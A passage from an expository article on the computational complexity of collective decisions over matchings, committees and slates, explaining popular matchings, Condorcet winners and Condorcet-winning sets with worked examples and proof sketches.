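| Highest utility for the worst-off voter | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
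| Producing a strongly Pareto optimal matching | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Testing weak Pareto optimality | coNP-complete | always passes | polynomial |
| Testing strong Pareto optimality | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Testing a Condorcet winner, weak or strong | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | polynomial |
| Does a weak Condorcet winner exist? | coNP-hard | always | always |
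| Does a strong Condorcet winner exist? | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | polynomial |

Boehmer and Dierking acknowledge a drawback of this restriction. A board member who cares only about where two applicants go must still name a post for the third, and the model gives that arbitrary choice the same weight as the other two. Under approval utilities, that choice can decide whether the member approves an outcome.

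### A handful of voters

Many hardness proofs need large electorates, with at least one voter for each clause of a formula, so they do not show that the problems are hard for a board of three or five people.

In all three utility models, a voter's utility depends only on how many parts of their ballot the outcome contains. With n voters, all that matters about an outcome is therefore its list of n overlaps, one per voter. If outcomes have at most s parts, there are at most (s + 1)ⁿ such lists, which is 1,331 for three voters and ten posts. If a group knows which lists some outcome achieves, it can answer the questions about welfare, Pareto optimality and weak Condorcet winners by comparing lists. To find an outcome with a given list, it deletes parts one at a time for as long as the list remains achievable. A strong Condorcet winner must also be the only outcome with its list. The hard part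 is finding out which lists are achievable, and how hard that is depends on the structure.

**Committees and slates.** A candidate's *type* is the set of voters who approve that candidate. With n voters there are at most 2ⁿ types, and candidates of the same type are interchangeable. When five voters choose ten of 100 candidates, they therefore only need to decide how many to take from each of at most 32 types. An integer program with these numbers as variables can check whether some committee gives everyone at least a certain overlap, or whether some committee dominates a given one. Finding a committee that beats the given one in a majority vote takes one such program for each choice of voters who must gain and a smaller group who may lose, which is at most 3⁵ = 243 programs. The number of variables is fixed when the number of voters is, and Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that such programs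 can be solved in polynomial time. The same method works for slates, where an issue's type is the set of voters who say yes to it.

When three voters each take a position on every issue and all issues count equally, the issue-wise majority is always the strong Condorcet winner, so finding it requires only a majority count on each issue. A rival slate can avoid losing to it only if at most one voter opposes the rival. On the issues where the two slates differ, at most one voter rejects the majority position on each issue, so there are at most as many rejections as issues. If one voter opposes the rival, the other two must each reject the majority position on at least half of these issues, and at least one of them on more than half. If nobody opposes the rival, all three must reject the majority position on at least half. Both cases require more rejections than issues, which is impossible.

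For any choice of how many edges to take from each type, a matroid intersection algorithm decides in polynomial time whether some spanning tree matches it. When the number of voters n is fixed, there are polynomially many such choices. Gustav Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem gives a neater method. Each voter v gets a variable x_v, and each edge is weighted by the product of the variables of the voters who want it. The theorem gives the sum, over all spanning trees, of the products of their edge weights as a determinant. With two voters, the coefficient of x₁³x₂² is the number of trees that contain exactly three edges from voter 1's ballot and two from voter 2's.

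**Matchings.** Boehmer and Dierking leave open whether egalitarian welfare under overlap utility can be maximized in polynomial time when the number of voters is constant. It can for two voters. Deleting the edges that neither voter wants leaves the union of two matchings, where each vertex has at most two edges, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. An algorithm can find the achievable overlaps along each one and then combine them.

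For any constant number of voters, the answer is yes if the algorithm may use random numbers. The algorithm builds a table with a row for each applicant and a column for each post, plus dummy rows and columns for vacancies. The entry for each eligible pair is the product of the variables of the voters who want it. The determinant of this table has one term for each complete assignment, but half the possible terms have a minus sign, so terms can cancel. For example, with two applicants and two posts, if all four entries are 1, the determinant is 0 although there are two assignments. Multiplying each entry by its own random number makes cancellation very unlikely. A nonzero coefficient then proves that a matching exists with the overlaps given by the exponents of that term. A zero coefficient could still be due to chance, but repeating the calculation with new random numbers makes this less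 likely. With three voters and ten posts, the algorithm finds the coefficients by interpolation from 1,331 determinants of a 20-by-20 table. For graphs that are not bipartite, a related matrix can be used in the same way.

This is a version of *exact matching*, which asks whether a graph with red and blue edges has a perfect matching (one that covers every vertex) with exactly t red edges. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis posed it in 1982, and Ketan Mulmuley, Umesh Vazirani and Vijay Vazirani soon found a randomised algorithm. An algorithm without random choices has been much harder to find. *Bipartite Exact Matching in P* (Du, 2026) gives one that takes on the order of N⁶ steps on bipartite graphs with N vertices on each side. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument except for eight statements, which are proved only on paper.

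Two colours sound like too few for several voters, but for a constant number of voters they are enough:

1. Let s be the largest number of edges in a matching, and give an edge the weight (s + 1)ᵛ⁻¹ for each voter v who wants it. The total weight of a matching, written in base s + 1, then lists the overlaps of all voters as its digits.
2. Replace each edge of weight w, for w of at least 1, by a path of 2w − 1 edges, and colour the first, third, fifth and so on red. A perfect matching uses either all the red edges of the path, which corresponds to choosing the original edge, or none of them.

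The number of red edges equals the total weight. If Du's theorem holds, the constant-voter question therefore has a positive answer for assigning applicants to posts, without randomness. The method is impractical because, for three voters who want ten different edges each, it would produce a graph with about 1,300 vertices on each side, and 1,300⁶ is about 5 × 10¹⁸.

No exact deterministic method is known for non-bipartite graphs, but an approximate one exists for three voters when no two of them want the same edge. Edges wanted by the first, second and third voters are coloured red, blue and yellow. *The red-blue-yellow matching problem* (Aprile and Di Summa, 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that approximates the largest matching with a given number of red edges and a given number of blue ones. It meets the red target exactly, misses the blue target by at most one, and returns a matching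 at most three edges smaller than the largest that meets both targets. If some matching gives every voter at least ten edges, then running the algorithm with targets of ten red and ten blue returns at least 27 edges, with ten for the first voter, nine or ten for the second and at least seven for the third.

### What hardness means for an actual vote

The hardness proofs for these problems use carefully constructed electorates, such as blocks of loyal voters that fall exactly one vote short. Real electorates are unlikely to have this structure. But real votes are also rarely single-switch or decided by three-fourths majorities, so for many of them neither the guarantees nor the hardness proofs are very informative.

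NP-hardness also does not imply that running time must grow exponentially, even if P ≠ NP. For 3-SAT, that stronger belief has usually rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time must grow exponentially with the number of variables. *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (Science Official, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said its models had disproved the hypothesis, and that independent researchers were examining the claim. A disproof would not show that P = NP, so the classifications in the tables stand either way.

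For moderate sizes, a group can hand the problem to an integer programming solver. To look for a rival that beats outcome X in a majority vote under overlap utility, the program needs one 0-1 variable for each part, which says whether the rival contains it, and two for each voter v:

- g(v) may be 1 only if v's overlap with the rival is at least one more than with X;
- l(v) may be 0 only if v's overlap with the rival is no smaller than with X.

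The rival must be feasible, and the sum of all g(v) must exceed the sum of all l(v). With 50 candidates and 100 voters, the program has 250 variables. Boehmer and Dierking, Baharav and colleagues, and Schünke report no experiments with such programs, so we can't tell from their papers how large a vote a solver could handle.

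## Is the task easier when each voter cares only about their own part?

In the internship example, the board members vote on an assignment that does not include them. Suppose instead that the interns vote, and each cares only about the post they would get. An intern is then indifferent between any two assignments that give them the same post.

Peter Gärdenfors introduced this kind of vote in 1975. A matching is *popular* if it loses a majority vote to no other matching, so a popular matching is a weak Condorcet winner. Connor, Langevin and colleagues (2025), in *The Popular Dimension of Matchings*, study three settings:

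- *House allocation*: people rank objects, such as houses or posts, and only the people vote.
- *Marriage*: there are two groups, and each person ranks members of the other group.
- *Roommates*: there is one group, and each person ranks the others.

In all three, everyone prefers any partner or object on their list to having none.

### Why a popular matching is easy to recognise

To compare a matching M with a rival N, give each person a vote of +1 if they prefer what they get in N, −1 if they prefer what they get in M, and 0 if they are indifferent. N beats M if the votes add up to more than 0. A matching has at most one edge at each person, so each vote depends on a single edge of N. We can therefore add up the votes edge by edge:

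1. Give each of the n people a private object that stands for being unmatched. Everyone then has exactly one edge in every matching we need to consider.
2. For each person at an edge, count 2 if they like the edge better than what they have in M, 1 if they like it equally, and 0 if they like it less. The weight of the edge is the sum of these numbers. In house allocation only one person is involved.
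3. Each number is a vote plus 1, so the total weight of N is n plus the sum of the votes.
4. Find a maximum-weight matching. M itself weighs n, so M is popular exactly when nothing weighs more. If something does, the heaviest matching is the rival that beats M by the largest margin.

Edmonds' algorithm does the last step in polynomial time for all three settings, even when rankings contain ties. *Testing popularity in linear time via maximum matching* (2023) gives a faster test.

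For example, suppose interns a, b and c all rank three posts in the order x, y, z, and M gives x to a, y to b and z to c. The weights are:

| Intern | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 2 | 2 | 1 |

M has weight 3, but the matching that gives x to b, y to c and z to a has weight 4. It beats M by two votes to one, because b and c each move up one post and only a moves down. The same change defeats every assignment that fills all three posts, and any other assignment loses to one that gives an unassigned intern an empty post. So no popular matching exists. Repeating the change leads back to M after three steps, so the majorities form a cycle.

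Under overlap utility, a voter's vote is the sign of a sum over several edges. Suppose a voter wants edges e and f, and the current matching contains neither. A rival matching gets this voter's vote whether it contains one of these edges or both. Edge f therefore adds a vote only if e is missing, so no fixed weight can represent its effect. Total utility is a sum of edge weights, but the majority margin is not, and testing whether a matching is a Condorcet winner is coNP-complete.

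The weights also give a test for *strongly popular* matchings, which beat every other matching. Any other matching lacks at least one edge of M, counting edges to private objects. We can therefore go through the edges of M and, for each one, compute the maximum weight of a matching without that edge. M is strongly popular exactly when all of these maximum weights are below n.

### When does a popular matching exist?

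**House allocation.** Abraham, Irving and colleagues (2007), in *Popular Matchings*, found a simple description of popular matchings when rankings have no ties. Call a person's *reserve* the house they like best among those that nobody ranks first, or their private object if there is no such house. A matching is popular exactly when it meets two conditions:

- every house that somebody ranks first goes to a person who ranks it first;
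- every person gets their first choice or their reserve.

Suppose a matching meets both conditions. A person can do better than their reserve only by taking a house that somebody ranks first. The current holder also ranks that house first, so losing it leaves them worse off. Different people take different houses, so at least as many people end up worse off as better off.

Suppose a matching breaks one of the conditions. If b holds a house that a ranks first and b does not, we can give it to a and move b to b's own first choice. If b has something worse than their reserve, we can move b to the reserve and move its current holder to that holder's first choice. Either way, two people gain and at most one loses. If the house that a or b moves into is empty, one person gains and nobody loses.

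In the example, x is everyone's first choice and y is everyone's reserve, so three interns would have to share two posts. We can draw each person as a line between their first choice and their reserve. A popular matching exists exactly when no connected part of this drawing has more people than houses. Abraham and colleagues' algorithm takes time proportional to the total length of the rankings. With ties it is slower but still takes polynomial time. Mohammad Mahdian proved that with many people and random rankings, a popular matching is unlikely to exist unless there are at least about 1.42 houses per person.

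**Marriage.** A matching is *stable* if no two people prefer each other to what they have. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists in the marriage setting, and their algorithm finds one quickly. Gärdenfors showed that stable matchings are popular when rankings have no ties. If two people are paired in a rival matching but not in the stable one, they cannot both gain, because they would then prefer each other to what they have in the stable matching. Since there are no ties, at least one of them loses. People without a partner in the rival cannot gain either, so the rival never wins the vote.

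If preferences can include ties, a popular matching may not exist. Connor and colleagues turn posts into people who are indifferent between all interns, and add dummies so that everyone has a partner available. Only the interns' preferences then matter, so the three-intern example becomes a marriage problem without a popular matching. With ties, deciding whether a popular matching exists is NP-complete.

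In the roommates problem, a popular matching may not exist even when no preferences are tied. Suppose a prefers b to c, b prefers c to a, and c prefers a to b. If a and b share a room, b and c would both rather share with each other. The other two pairs lose the vote in the same way.

A popular matching can also exist where no stable one does. In an example by Péter Biró, Robert Irving and David Manlove, a fourth person, d, joins three people with the preferences just described. The other three rank d last, while d likes c best, then b, then a. The matching that pairs a with b and c with d is not stable, because b and c prefer each other to their partners. If b and c pair up, they gain but a and d lose, so the vote is a tie. No other matching beats the original one, so it is popular.

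Gupta, Misra and colleagues (2018) proved in *Popular Matching in Roommates Setting is NP-hard* that deciding whether a popular matching exists is NP-complete for roommates. The problem is in NP because the weight test can quickly check whether a given matching is popular. When voters judge the whole matching, no such fast check is known for a Condorcet winner.

**Strongly popular matchings** are easier to find when there are no ties, even for roommates. If two people prefer each other to what they have, pairing them makes two people better off and at most two worse off, so the original matching does not beat the new one. A strongly popular matching must therefore be stable. Stable matchings never lose a vote, so if there are two, neither beats the other and neither is strongly popular. We can therefore run Irving's 1985 algorithm, which finds a stable matching or shows that there is none,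 and check whether the one it finds is strongly popular. In house allocation, a matching is strongly popular only if everyone gets their first choice, since giving one more person their first choice makes at most one other person worse off.

### Larger groups

In the games mentioned earlier, where people split into groups of any size, each person's vote again depends on a sum of values. Testing whether a partition is popular is coNP-complete, and deciding whether a popular partition exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Bullinger and Gilboa's proof builds on a small game that resembles the three-intern example. Three people all value one companion at 1 and another at 2, the two companions do not care which of the three they join, and all other company is unbearable. The companions correspond to the posts, and being alone corresponds to having no post.

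*Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games* (Gilboa, 2026) shows that the strong version is complete for the class PCW (Polynomial Condorcet Winner). PCW contains every problem that reduces to deciding whether there is a strong Condorcet winner among strings of bits, when a circuit computes each voter's utility. The question is therefore as hard when voters add up values within groups as it is for any utilities that a computer can evaluate efficiently. PCW contains every problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an NP oracle, but it is probably smaller than Σ₂ᵖ.

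The problem becomes easy if nobody assigns a negative value to anybody. Putting everyone in one group is then at least as good for each person as any other group, so it is always popular and is the only possible strong winner. Gilboa proves that it is a strong winner exactly when linking every pair in which one person values the other positively connects everybody.

### Choosing several outcomes when none wins

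A group without a Condorcet winner could use a lottery. If the three interns choose each assignment in their cycle with probability ⅓, every intern has an equal chance of each post. Against any fixed assignment, the lottery wins as many votes on average as it loses. Results by Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn imply that such a lottery always exists.

A group may also choose more than one outcome, with each voter judging the set by their favourite member. A set is *Condorcet-winning* if, for every rival outcome, the voters who prefer the rival to everything in the set do not outnumber those who prefer some member of the set to the rival. The *Condorcet dimension* of an election is the size of its smallest Condorcet-winning set, which is 1 exactly when a weak Condorcet winner exists.

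Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine, who introduced the idea, showed that the dimension grows at most logarithmically with the number of candidates. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gave the first constant bound, and Song and colleagues lowered it to five in June 2025. *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (Colinot and Newman, 2026) reports that five was still the best general bound in September 2026, and follows Ramakrishnan's short proof of it. The proof starts by supposing that for any five candidates there is a challenger whom at least half of the voters prefer to all five.

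1. There is a probability distribution over the candidates such that, if we draw five candidates from it at random, their challenger has the same distribution. A fixed-point theorem guarantees this, because the challenger's distribution changes continuously with the one we draw from. (A draw may repeat a candidate, which does not affect the argument.)
2. For one voter, go down the ranking until the candidates passed have a total probability of at least 0.33. Let T be the candidate where this happens.
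3. If the voter prefers the challenger to all five, then either the challenger ranks above T or all five rank below T. The probability of a challenger above T is less than 0.33, and the probability of five candidates below T is at most 0.67⁵, or about 0.135.
4. On average, therefore, less than 46.5% of the voters prefer the challenger. This contradicts the assumption that at least half always do.

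With four candidates, the smallest total this argument can reach is about 53%, so it does not show that four are enough. The conjecture is that three are always enough. *Condorcet-Winning Sets and Peer Selection in Planar Metric Elections* (2026) proves that four are enough when voters and candidates are points in the plane and voters prefer candidates who are closer in straight-line distance.

These bounds assume that voters rank all candidates without ties, but people who care only about their own post are indifferent between many matchings. Indifferent voters do not count, so a small minority can be enough to defeat a set.

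### Two Pareto optimal matchings are enough

For house allocation, the Condorcet dimension is at most 2. Connor and colleagues proved this in September 2025. In February 2026, Kavitha, Matuschke and Schmidt-Kraepelin gave a simpler reason in *Condorcet Dimension and Pareto Optimality for Matchings and Beyond*, showing that every Pareto optimal set of two matchings is Condorcet-winning. A set of two matchings is Pareto optimal if no other set of at most two matchings improves somebody's best object without worsening anybody else's.

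Such a set is easy to find when rankings have no ties. We make two copies of every object and let people choose in turn. In the example, a takes x, b takes the other copy of x, and c takes y. One matching gives x to a and y to c, and the other gives x to b. A rival matching has only one x. If c gets it, c gains but a and b lose. If anyone else gets it, nobody gains and a or b loses. In the firm's terms, if every post had two places, the firm could make an assignment that no assignment with single places beats.

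The proof for rankings without ties compares the set with a rival N. Only the better of the two matchings matters to each person, so we can assume that each person has an object in only one of them.

1. Take a person r who prefers N, and let o be the object r gets there. Both matchings in the set must give o to somebody, since otherwise r could take the unused copy and the set would not be Pareto optimal. The two holders are different people, and neither has o in N. Draw an arrow from r to each of them.
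2. Nobody has two incoming arrows, because only one person has o in N.
3. The arrows cannot form a cycle. If they did, everyone on it could take their object in N from the next person on the cycle. All of them would gain and nobody else would be affected, so the set would not be Pareto optimal.
4. The arrows therefore form trees in which everyone who prefers N has two branches and everyone at the end of a branch prefers the set. Such a tree always has more ends than branching points, so more people prefer the set than prefer N.

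The set thus beats every rival unless one gives everyone the same object as the set does. In that case, Pareto optimality implies that this rival gives everyone their first choice and is a strong Condorcet winner by itself.

A single Pareto optimal matching fails because each person who prefers N then has only one arrow. In the example, c prefers N and takes y from b, who also prefers N and takes x from a. Two people in this chain prefer N and only one doesn't.

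The result requires everyone to have the same number of votes. If c had five votes and the others one each, the set above would lose five to two against a rival that gives x to c. Connor and colleagues' algorithm handles unequal votes by taking the people with the most votes first.

The result also requires that voters care only about their own part. Suppose 100 residents each care about all twenty yes-no issues on a ballot. One wants yes on all, one wants yes on all but the last, and 98 want no on all. The first two residents' ideal slates form a Pareto optimal pair, because replacing either slate makes the resident who wanted it worse off. But the pair loses 98 to 2 against the slate with no on every issue.

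For roommates without ties, Connor and colleagues build two matchings from a chain. The chain starts with any person, and each person is followed by their favourite among those not yet in a chain. If nobody on their list is left, a new chain starts with anyone who remains. The links go alternately into the two matchings. Suppose somebody prefers their partner in a rival matching to both of their neighbours in the chain. That partner must have joined the chain earlier and been followed by someone they preferred to this person, so everyone who gains from the rival matching has a partner who loses.

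| Setting | Testing a popular matching | Does a popular matching exist? | Largest Condorcet dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| House allocation, with or without ties | polynomial | polynomial | 2 |
| Marriage without ties | polynomial | always | 1 |
| Marriage with ties | polynomial | NP-complete | 2 or 3 |
| Roommates without ties | polynomial | NP-complete | 2 |
| Roommates with ties | polynomial | NP-complete | 2 or 3 |

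### How far the result extends

Kavitha and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where only some sets of objects can be used together, as long as those sets form a *matroid*. In a matroid, any part of an allowed set is also allowed, and if one allowed set is larger than another, some object from the larger set can be added to the smaller one. For instance, a university may be able to run at most twenty of the thirty courses it lists. Two matchings still suffice, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds them even if rankings have ties. This version also covers delegated voting, in which each person ranks the people who might vote for them and the delegations must not form a cycle.

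The theorem also holds when people cannot compare some objects, but then a Pareto optimal matching may not exist. Suppose three people all prefer object 0 to object 2 and have no preference between any other two objects. If person 0 has object 0, person 1 has object 1 and person 2 has object 2, everyone can move to the next object, with person 2 moving to object 0. Person 2 gains, and the others have no preference between their old and new objects. The same move is again an improvement in the new matching, so the improvements never end. This cannot happen with rankings, because a chain of improvements could not return to its start.

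The dimension can then be large. Suppose 111 people all prefer one special post to each of 100 ordinary posts, and cannot compare either kind with ten neutral posts. Ten matchings can assign the special post or a neutral one at most 110 times, so at least one person never gets either. A rival matching can give that person the special post and move everyone who had it to neutral posts. That person gains and nobody loses, so ten matchings are not enough. In general, n people may need about √n matchings, and √(2n), rounded up, always suffice. Under a matroid constraint, n people may need n matchings. Kavitha and colleagues prove that, for partial preferences of this kind, it is NP-complete to decide whether a Pareto optimal matching exists, and also to decide, for any fixed k of 2 or more, whether some set of at most k matchings is Condorcet-winning.

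Requiring everyone to have an object also means that a Pareto-optimal pair of assignments may not win, even when rankings have no ties. Kavitha and colleagues construct a case where only one pair of complete assignments gives two particular people their first choices. That pair is Pareto optimal because any other pair would deny at least one of them their first choice, yet everyone else prefers a single rival assignment to both assignments in the pair. The counterexample does not rule out that a different pair would win.
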